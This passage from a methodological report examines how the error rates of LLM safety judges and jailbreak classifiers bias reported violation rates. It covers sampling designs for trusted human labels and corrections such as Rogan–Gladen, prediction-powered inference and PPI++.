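Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms. This works well for the HarmBench classifier because it misses few violations. The corrected rate is 44%, and the true rate is 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction would lower the rate from 8.4% to 7.9% and leave nearly all of the error, as Gao acknowledges.

Even for the classifier, the precision figure applies only where violations are about as common as in Gao's sample. The classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless responses. If only 5% of a model's responses were harmful, the classifier would flag about 20% of them all, and multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would lower the estimate only to 17%.

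Another shortcut is to treat the violation rate from a judge that misses many violations as a lower bound. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) calls its attack success rates conservative because its judge missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms on 270 responses labelled by experts. The error rates it reports, 9.6% and 3.7%, are shares of all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were violations and 75 were not, so the judge missed about 13% of violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless responses.

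With those error rates, the judge understates the true rate only when more than half of the responses are violations, as in the labelled sample, where about 72% were. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the same judge would report about 21%. A judge's rate may therefore be a lower bound for the models in a study that violate policy most often, but not for the safest ones.

### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

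Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reach the much harsher conclusion that judges do only slightly better than chance at assessing jailbreak attempts. They gathered 6,642 human labels for responses to 100 harmful requests. The responses came from four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, under five prompting conditions, including simply making the request. They then tested four trained classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

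The classifiers' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the model, the prompting condition and the topic, and the effect of each depended on the others. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Adjusting a judge's threshold didn't help much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, a classifier called JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the condition, of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one.

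These figures depend heavily on how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. Most jailbreak attempts fail and produce an obvious refusal, and the researchers considered labelling these a waste of annotators' time. So they first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on every response, and people labelled only the ones it flagged.

The paper reports that this labelling found 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. Annotators scored harm from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful, and the paper notes that each higher score was rarer than the one before, so harmful responses can't make up more than 60% of the total. If the counts are right, only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags was correct.

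Schwinn and colleagues then measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the subset, and these responses are likely to be difficult for other judges too. To see how this affects accuracy, suppose a model gives 1,000 responses. StrongREJECT flags 100, half of them harmful as in the subset, and clears the other 900, which are all harmless. A second judge then labels all 1,000.

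| Type of response | Number | Flagged by the second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, cleared by StrongREJECT | 900 | 9 |
| Harmless, flagged by StrongREJECT | 78 | 55 |
| Harmful | 22 | 18 |

On a balanced sample of the flagged responses, the second judge would be right about 56% of the time, because it catches 82% of the harmful responses but clears only 29% of the harmless ones. On all 1,000 responses, it is right 93% of the time, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 93%, but its labels give a violation rate of 8.2% when the true rate is 2.2%.

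The study's headline exaggerates how bad the judges are across all responses, but its warning about inflated attack success rates still holds. The study also can't show how many violations judges miss in ordinary use, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT cleared.

Other tests of the same classifiers support this reading. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), the HarmBench classifier labelled 83 of 100 responses correctly and Llama Guard 3 labelled 92 correctly. Half of those responses were harmful, as in the coin-flip study, so balancing alone can't explain that study's low accuracy. Its selection of hard harmless responses probably explains much of it, though the models and labelling rules also differed. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people labelled responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Llama Guard 3 agreed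 with them on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90, and all five of its errors were false alarms.

### Counting a request as broken after many attempts

False alarms matter more when testers try the same request many times. Red-teaming studies commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, and its errors are independent. If 1,000 attempts all produce harmless responses, there is a 63% chance that the judge flags at least one and the attack counts as a success.

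One method that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest success rate according to the judge's verdicts, but the lowest after they multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting the request as broken. This helps if the judge's errors are mostly random, but less if the judge consistently mislabels responses to that request. Adding more judges has the same weakness, because the four classifiers evidently share many of their mistakes. On several of the 100 requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. On responses that three of the classifiers had all got wrong, the accuracy of the fourth fell to 17% in one case.

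### The same content in a different style

A judge's error rates can also change when only the writing style of the responses changes. Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the responses were.

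Bullet points made little difference, but stories were harder to judge. This table compares error rates for the original responses and the stories.

| Judge | Violations missed, original | Violations missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
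| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The 24-point increase in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate amounts to only 12 more misses among 50 harmful responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a change of this size could easily distort a comparison between models. If 20% of a model's responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 35% of all responses in the original style and 24% of those written as stories. A new model that differed only in writing its responses as stories would therefore appear to violate policy almost a third less often. With Llama Guard 3, the measured rate would instead rise from 29% to 34%.

 

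People can also mislead judges on purpose, and both Gao and Eiras and colleagues did so while leaving the harmful content in place.

### Rates from red-teaming tools

Companies often test models with automated scanners, which send many kinds of adversarial prompts and report a success rate for each. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner whose built-in evaluators mostly look for particular words or patterns. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge them as well.

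The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. They differed on 97% of responses in the Misleading category and about 1% in the Continuation category. The choice of evaluator can therefore almost entirely determine some rates in a scanner's report while barely affecting others.

To estimate which verdicts were right, Erez and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.2 as a reference for the 22 unstable categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 89% of responses, while Garak's built-in evaluators agreed with it on 72%. The built-in evaluators still did better in four categories, so replacing all of them with Grok-4.1 was slightly less accurate than replacing 17. A majority vote of three language models agreed with the reference 88% of the time, no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

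The reference was imperfect. It agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 responses, with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. Language models may also share errors, which would inflate their agreement with one another. Erez and colleagues report that rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. They set each margin equal to the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the reference disagreed, so a rate would be off by the full margin only if every disagreement went the same way.

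### What a large safety benchmark found

MLCommons published the error rates of its judge when it extended AILuminate to jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested five candidate judges on 921 labelled items that covered all 12 hazards and had been altered with the benchmark's attack techniques. The chosen judge missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses. One rejected candidate missed 84.8% of violations but wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless responses, and another missed 11.4% but wrongly flagged 75.9%.

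Across 39 text models, the average reported violation rate was 20.1% on ordinary hazardous prompts and 39.9% on jailbreak versions of them. In testing, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses. At that error rate, it would report a violation rate of 29.7% even for models that never violated the policy, which is higher than the 20.1% reported for ordinary prompts. The judge must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless responses on ordinary prompts than it did in the test.

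If the measured error rates apply to the jailbreak responses, their true violation rate was about (39.9 − 29.7) / (82.9 − 29.7), or 19%, roughly half the reported rate. Some, and conceivably most, of the reported 20-point increase could then come from the judge raising more false alarms on jailbreaks. The calculation is rough because the labelled items may differ from the models' actual responses, but it shows why a judge needs separate error rates for the two conditions.

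Goel and colleagues argue that the judge is consistent enough to support grades, which mostly depend on how a system's violation rate compares with a reference system's. But so many false alarms make different systems look more alike. Suppose the reference system violates the policy 5% of the time and another system 15% of the time. The second system should get the lowest grade, Poor, because its rate is three times the reference rate. Given the measured error rates, the judge would report rates of about 32% and 38%, a ratio of 1.16, and the second system would get a Good.

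MLCommons says these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Ghosh and colleagues likewise warn that the judge's errors in the original AILuminate benchmark leave a range of possible scores that can span more than one grade.

The same underlying judge did much better on a narrower task. For prompts that combine an image with a question such as "Should I do this?", Goel and colleagues gave the judge new instructions that count any encouragement as unsafe. With these instructions, it missed 5.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless responses on unaltered prompts. The simpler rule and the absence of jailbreaks probably both contributed to the improvement.

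### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

The rarest cases come from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. These rates describe what users write, not how often the model violates policy, but an evaluator has to find such conversations before checking how the model responded. OpenAI says that detecting a useful share of them means accepting false positives, and that small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly.

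OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. On more than 1,000 of these about mental health, its automated evaluation scored an updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the desired behaviour, up from 27% for the previous version, so noncompliant responses fell by 89%. Clinicians who graded 677 responses found a 39% fall in undesired ones, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. Because the baselines differ, the two results can't be used to check each other. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't report the automated graders' sensitivity or specificity.

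The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses. Suppose each clinician matches the profession's considered view with probability a, and errs equally often in both directions and independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so agreement of 71–77% means each is right about 82–87% of the time. Even a perfect automated grader would agree with a single clinician no more often than that.

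## How should a judge be checked against a trusted sample?

An evaluator checks a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels on a set of responses called the trusted sample. Mistakes in selecting or labeling these responses can make a poor judge look good.

### From the policy to the error rates

The evaluator first fixes the policy and the rate to be estimated, for example how often one model's responses to a given set of 10,000 prompts violate version 2 of the policy. The annotators and the judge both need to use that version, because if the wording changes halfway through, the later labels measure a different property from the earlier ones.

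The trusted sample should be a random subset of the responses that the benchmark will score. A judge's results on a public benchmark are a poor substitute, because judges that do well on one task often do worse on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, 11 of them moved four or more places between benchmarks.

Annotators then label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, since seeing a verdict tends to bias their labels towards it. The evaluator should mix flagged and cleared responses in random order, because annotators given all the flagged responses in one batch soon notice that most look bad and can guess the verdicts. Preferably, the evaluator should also hide which model wrote each response.

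When annotators disagree, someone settles the label, again without seeing the judge's verdict. If one person labels everything and an expert reviews only the labels that differ from the judge's, the check favours the judge. The judge's measured accuracy can rise but not fall, because the review can remove disagreements but not add them. Labels that the annotator and the judge both got wrong also go uncorrected. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this mistake discrepant analysis.

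The evaluator also needs to measure the judge on different responses from those used to improve its prompt. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts that all have a true sensitivity of 85% and tests each on 50 violations. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best will score about 94% by luck. The same applies to a trained classifier's threshold, which Collot and colleagues advise setting with separate labelled data.

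The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items to tune the settings of the model under test and 20–30% for the final measurement. A judge usually needs most of the labelled responses for the final measurement instead. Tuning a judge takes few examples because simple grading prompts often work about as well as elaborate ones. Keeping only 20% of 500 labelled responses for the final measurement would leave 100, which might include just ten violations.

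Once tuning ends, the evaluator freezes the judge, recording the model version, the provider, the full prompt, the temperature, any threshold, and the code that turns the judge's output into a yes or no. The frozen judge has to label both the trusted sample and the full set of responses. Otherwise, the measured error rates will be for a different judge from the one used to estimate the pass or violation rate.

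The last step is to count the four kinds of outcome and compute sensitivity and specificity, each with its own confidence interval. The margin of error for sensitivity depends on how many responses in the sample are positive according to the reference label, and the margin for specificity depends on how many are negative. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, by engineers at the job site Indeed, describes a judge that classified about 4,000 records, of which people checked about 100. The judge's measured sensitivity was 73.5% and its specificity was 77.8%. If about half of the checked records were positive, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

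The usual formula for a margin of error, based on √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. If a judge catches all eight violations in a sample, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count for each class. Eight out of eight then becomes nine out of ten, and the interval runs from about 71% to 100%.

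### Three ways to draw the sample

When passes and failures are both common, a simple random sample works well. If a model passes about half of its tasks, 400 labels will include about 200 passes and 200 failures, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 4 points. The sample also gives the agreement rate and precision without adjustment.

A judge is harder to check when violations are rare. The judge from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Applied to 10,000 responses, of which 100 are violations, it flags 288, 90 of them correctly, and clears the other 9,712. This table shows roughly what an evaluator who can collect 788 human labels would learn about the judge from each of three sampling designs. The figures for the first two designs use Lee and colleagues' adjustment.

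| Design | Violations in the sample | 95% range for sensitivity | 95% range for specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | about 8 | 55–100% | 97–99% |
| Balanced by true label | 394 | 87–93% | 96–99% |
| All 288 flagged responses and 500 cleared ones | 90 or slightly more | 61–100% | 98.0% |

Nearly all of the labels in the simple random sample go to harmless responses. The sample would probably contain between 3 and 13 violations, too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

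The balanced sample looks best for measuring sensitivity. Collot and colleagues consider a balanced set ideal for measuring a judge, though they acknowledge that rare violations are expensive to collect. These responses contain only 100 violations, so most of the 394 violations in the balanced sample would have to come from other models or from red-teaming exercises. If those are more blatant than the model's own violations, the measured sensitivity will be too high. The balanced sample would also overstate precision, at about 98%, when only 31% of the flags on the real responses are correct.

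A balanced sample also contains fewer harmless responses, which matters a lot when violations are rare. If the true violation rate is 1% and the judge's specificity is somewhere between 96% and 99%, false alarms could make up about 1% to 4% of all responses. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a small pilot, such as ten responses of each true label, and use its results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two classes.

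Sampling by the judge's verdict avoids the main problem with the balanced design, because the evaluator already has a verdict for every response. It makes sense to label all the flagged responses, since they are few and include most of the violations, but only a random sample of the cleared responses, which are numerous and almost all harmless.

The results then need weights. Each of the 288 flagged responses counts once, while each of the 500 cleared ones counts about 19 times (9,712 / 500). If an evaluator found no violations among the cleared responses and pooled all 788 labels without weights, the violation rate would appear to be 11.4% and the judge's specificity 72%, instead of the true 1% and 98%.

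### What finding no missed violations proves

Labelling all 288 flags shows that 90 are correct, so the precision for this batch of responses has no sampling error. All the remaining uncertainty is in the 9,712 cleared responses.

Suppose the evaluator labels a random sample of 500 responses that the judge cleared and finds no violations. If a share p of the cleared responses were violations, the probability of finding none would be about (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the share is no higher than about 0.6%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by putting the upper limit at about 3/n after n checks with no violations.

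Even an upper limit of 0.6% allows for about 58 violations among 9,712 items. The batch could therefore contain from 90 to 148 violations, which would put the judge's sensitivity between 100% and 61%. The violation rate could be from 0.9% to about 1.5%.

Finding no violations would also be unsurprising. The judge has actually missed 10, and a random sample of 500 cleared responses would include none of them about 60% of the time. If the sample included one, it would represent about 19 missed violations, and the estimated sensitivity would drop from 100% to 82%. An estimate that one label can change this much should always be reported with its interval.

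Labeling more responses reduces the uncertainty slowly. To be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than 10 violations, the evaluator would have to label about 2,300 cleared responses and find no violations. If the judge had missed exactly 10, the evaluator would find none of them only about 7% of the time.

A better approach is to label a larger share of the cleared responses that are more likely to contain violations. If the judge outputs a probability, the evaluator can label more of those that scored just below the threshold. The evaluator can also run a second judge and label more of the cleared responses that it flags. Each group then needs its own weight in the estimate. The evaluator still has to sample some responses from the least suspicious group, because otherwise the check can't detect violations that look harmless to both judges.

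### Which measure answers which question

The same trusted sample can produce half a dozen measures of a judge's quality, and some of them depend heavily on how common violations are. This table shows the measures for one judge as the violation rate falls, with sensitivity fixed at 90% and specificity at 98%.

| Measure | 50% violations | 10% violations | 1% violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
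| Agreement rate | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Precision | 98% | 83% | 31% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Kappa falls by almost half, although the judge hasn't changed, because chance agreement is very high when violations are rare. With 1% violations, a judge that flagged the same number of responses at random would still agree with the reference on 96.2% of all responses. The real judge can therefore beat chance by at most 3.8 points, and its errors, which affect 2.1% of responses, remove more than half of that margin. With 50% violations, chance agreement is 50%, so errors on 6% of responses remove little of the 50-point margin.

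Kappa is still useful for comparing annotators with each other when there is no reference label. But it makes little sense to compare the kappa of a judge tested on ordinary conversations with that of a judge tested on jailbreaks, or to require a kappa of 0.8 regardless of the violation rate.

F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of correct flags, false alarms and misses. It leaves out the safe responses that the judge correctly cleared, so its value depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. With 1% violations, F1 is 0.46 if a violation is the positive class and 0.99 if a safe response is. Macro-F1 averages the two, which removes this arbitrary choice, but it still changes with the violation rate.

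Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two always rank judges in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge to compare models, because the gap a judge measures between two models is the true gap multiplied by J. They tested this by simulating 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of the simulations, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for the agreement rate and 62% for F1.

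The simulation probably doesn't reflect most real choices between judges. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. Evaluators usually choose among judges that are all fairly good, and J may not be enough to decide between them.

In an example from Collot and colleagues, judge A catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless responses, while judge B catches only 20% but raises no false alarms. They prefer judge A because its J is 0.225, against 0.20. But suppose the judges compare two models with true violation rates of 20% and 10%. Judge A would flag 7.0% and 4.75% of their responses, while judge B would flag 4% and 2%. Judge A's gap is slightly wider, but its false alarms add so much noise that it would need about 50% more responses to detect the difference equally reliably.

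A report that publishes a rate needs to give the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, because no single summary determines the size or direction of the bias in that rate. Precision is the relevant measure when people review the flagged responses, because it determines how much of their time goes to false alarms.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Many evaluators want a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge is good enough, but none of these measures has a natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that uses human annotators as the standard. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

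The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator agree with the others. On each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label, and the left-out annotator is scored the same way. The higher score wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats the annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

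Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where all the models tested passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each domain separately.

Most annotation projects can't run this test as designed, because different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to work when they do. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two annotators. By default, a judge passes if the evaluator can be confident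 that substituting its labels increases disagreement by less than 10%.

With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. Omar and colleagues could check the results on one dataset, a set of images, because it also had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

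A pass means less when people hardly agree. On the DICES safety conversations described earlier, human agreement was 0.20, so disagreement was 0.80 and the permitted loss was 0.08. A judge could therefore reduce agreement from 0.20 to nearly 0.12, a loss of about 40%, and still pass. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

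### Why a judge that passes can still give a biased rate

When violations are rare, the original test can pass a judge that never flags anything. Suppose 5% of responses are violations and three experts label every response correctly. The judge loses to each expert on 5% of items and ties on the rest. Since the margin for experts is 20 points, it would easily pass with 100 items, even though it would report a violation rate of zero for every model.

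Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data, where human annotators gave 89% of a set of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the only one to give top scores nearly as often, and it did far better on the test than any other model. Yet its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases. The newer test largely avoids the problem by correcting for chance.

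Neither change guarantees an unbiased rate, because both tests measure how often a judge errs, not whether its errors cancel out. Suppose a model passes half of its tasks. Each human annotator mislabels 10% of the passes and 10% of the failures, so their labels still give a pass rate of 50%. The judge labels every pass correctly but also accepts 18% of the failures. It mislabels only 9% of responses, fewer than any annotator, but its labels give a pass rate of 59%.

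This judge would usually pass the original test with 100 items, even with the smallest recommended margin. Given enough items, it would also pass the newer test, because replacing a person with the judge raises Krippendorff's alpha slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.65. So it's reasonable to use the judge in place of one member of a panel, where the other members can outvote it. When the judge is the only labeler, nothing offsets its leniency, and the estimate is 9 points too high.

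### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on this draft and is for organizations that test other companies' models.

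The Network asks evaluators to validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. Evaluators should also check the grader for bias and report results with their uncertainty. Optional steps include using several judges or rubrics, measuring agreement between them, and applying prediction-powered inference, a way of correcting the judge's average error.

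The Network leaves the sample size and the accuracy a judge must reach to the evaluator. When violations are rare, the evaluator can draw the sample by the judge's verdict and still have a "representative" sample after applying the weights. Read literally, the term suggests a simple random sample, which would contain very few violations. The guidance deals mostly with tests of ability and excludes red teaming, so there is the least official guidance for the benchmarks with the rarest positives.

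*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes analysing judges with Bayesian generalised linear models, a type of regression. In a simple version, the chance that a response gets a pass depends on which AI model wrote it and on whether a person or a judge graded it. The effect of the grader measures how lenient the judge is compared with people. A further term can show whether the judge is especially lenient towards one AI model. The analysis gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

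UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents the main advantage of its regression approach as answering the research question and checking the judge in the same analysis. This suits an evaluator who has human and automated grades for several models, since one regression can use all of them. The approach still needs good human labels, because an accurate judge will look lenient if the human graders are too harsh.

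### When to check again

A judge's measured error rates apply to one version of the judge, one policy, and one population of responses. If any of these changes, the judge needs to be checked again, but the amount of new labelling required varies a lot.

A new version of the judge is the easiest change to handle. The human labels are still valid, so the evaluator can run the new version on the trusted sample and recalculate. It also helps to run it on the full set of responses and label any that only the new version flags. In the earlier example, if the new version flagged 40 of the 9,712 responses that the old one had cleared, labelling those 40 would give its exact precision on the batch and might uncover some of the 10 missed violations. But if the evaluator keeps adjusting the judge in response to these results, the trusted sample becomes tuning data, and the evaluator needs fresh labels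 to measure the final version.

A policy change can make the human labels wrong. If the new wording affects only one category, such as medical advice, people may need to relabel only the responses that could fall into it. The judge's prompt will also need the new wording, so the evaluator has to recalculate every error rate.

A new mix of prompts can change a judge's overall error rates even if its error rates on each kind of response stay the same. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violations involving weapons but only 60% of those involving misinformation. If weapons account for 80% of violations and misinformation for the rest, its overall sensitivity is 88%. If the weapons share falls to 40%, its sensitivity drops to 74%. An evaluator who has measured sensitivity separately for each category can recalculate the overall figure for a new mix, but this requires enough violations in every category.

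A new model needs fresh labels on its own responses, because it may fail in ways the judge has not encountered. Even a small random sample can reveal a large change in the judge's specificity. A change in sensitivity is much harder to detect, especially for a safer model, because it produces fewer violations on which to test the judge.

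## How can a small human sample correct the judge's rate?

The human labels that measure a judge's errors can also correct its rate. Several methods do this, and they can give noticeably different estimates from the same data.

An invented safety test shows how each one works. A model has answered 10,000 prompts, and a judge has labelled every response. People have also labelled a random 400 of the responses, which form the trusted sample:

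| | Human: violation | Human: no violation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: violation | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Judge: no violation | 8 | 272 | 280 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The judge's sensitivity is 72/80, or 90%, and its specificity is 272/320, or 85%. Of the other 9,600 responses, which have no human labels, the judge flags 3,168, or 33%.

The judge-only rate is 33%, which is too high because of false alarms. The human labels alone give 80/400, or 20%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. A correction is worth using here only if its standard error is below 2.0 points, because otherwise the evaluator could use the human labels alone.

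### Undoing the judge's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978, for medical screening tests. It starts from the earlier formula for the expected judge-only rate, which one can rearrange as

judge-only rate = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence,

where J is Youden's J. Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (judge-only rate − (1 − specificity)) / J.

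The subtraction removes the flags that the judge would raise even if nothing violated the policy. The division corrects for how much the judge shrinks real differences. In the example, the estimate is (0.33 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 24%.

The formula can produce impossible answers when the measured error rates don't apply to the responses being judged. For the ordinary prompts in AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark, the judge's rate was lower than its measured false-alarm rate, so the formula would give a violation rate of −18%.

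Lee and colleagues apply the estimator to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. They use this approximate variance:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Here f is the judge-only rate, θ is the corrected rate, n is the number of responses with only a judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negatives and positives in the trusted sample. The three terms in the brackets come from chance error in the judge-only rate, in the specificity and in the sensitivity.

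In the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.4 points. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for 72% of the variance, the sensitivity for 20% and the judge-only rate for 7%, so collecting more verdicts from the judge would barely reduce the error. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 29%.

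Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between positives and negatives. For a fairly accurate judge, they recommend about

m₀ / m₁ = (1/f − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate).

In the example, the recommendation means 285 negatives and 115 positives, which would give a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 for an equal split. But the random sample, with 320 negatives and 80 positives, does just as well. The recommendation is mainly useful for choosing from responses that already have human labels, since otherwise nobody knows which are positive.

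The estimator is slightly biased in small samples because it divides by an estimate of J. Lee and colleagues show that this bias soon becomes smaller than that of the judge-only rate as trusted labels are added. By their formula, about 30 labels are enough even for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of only 60%. Variance is a much bigger problem for such a judge, because J is 0.2 and dividing by it multiplies every chance error by five.

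### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on the trusted sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the other responses:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on the other responses − (judge's rate on the trusted sample − human rate on the trusted sample).

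In the example, the judge flags 30% of the trusted sample and people flag 20%, so the judge's average error is 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from the judge's rate of 33% gives an estimate of 23%.

To find the variance, score each trusted response 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for agreement. The average of these scores is the judge's average error, and their variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average error. The estimate's variance is then

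variance = f(1 − f)/n + (disagreement rate − average error²)/m,

where m is the size of the trusted sample. The judge and the human labels disagree on 56 of the 400 responses, or 14%, so the second term is (0.14 − 0.01)/400. The standard error is 1.9 points.

PPI is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the trusted sample is drawn at random from the same population. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as the method's central strength, since the errors of complex models are hard to characterize. PPI also works for numerical scores, where sensitivity and specificity have no direct equivalent.

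Although the PPI estimate is unbiased, in the example it is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone, and with a poor judge it can be less precise. Suppose half of all responses are violations and the judge labels each one by a fair coin flip. The disagreement rate is 50% and the average error is zero, so the second term of the variance is 0.5/m, twice the variance of the human rate alone (0.25/m).

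### Deciding how much weight to give the judge

Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic addressed this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the trusted sample).

A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. If the trusted sample is random, the judge's two rates have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight affects only the variance:

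variance = V(human)/m + λ² × V(judge) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2λ × C/m.

V(human) and V(judge) are the variances of a single human label and a single verdict, and C is their covariance, which measures how far the two go together. The λ² term is the noise that the judge adds. The last term is the noise it removes, because a trusted sample with unusually many violations usually has unusually many flags too. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

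λ = (n / (n + m)) × C / V(judge).

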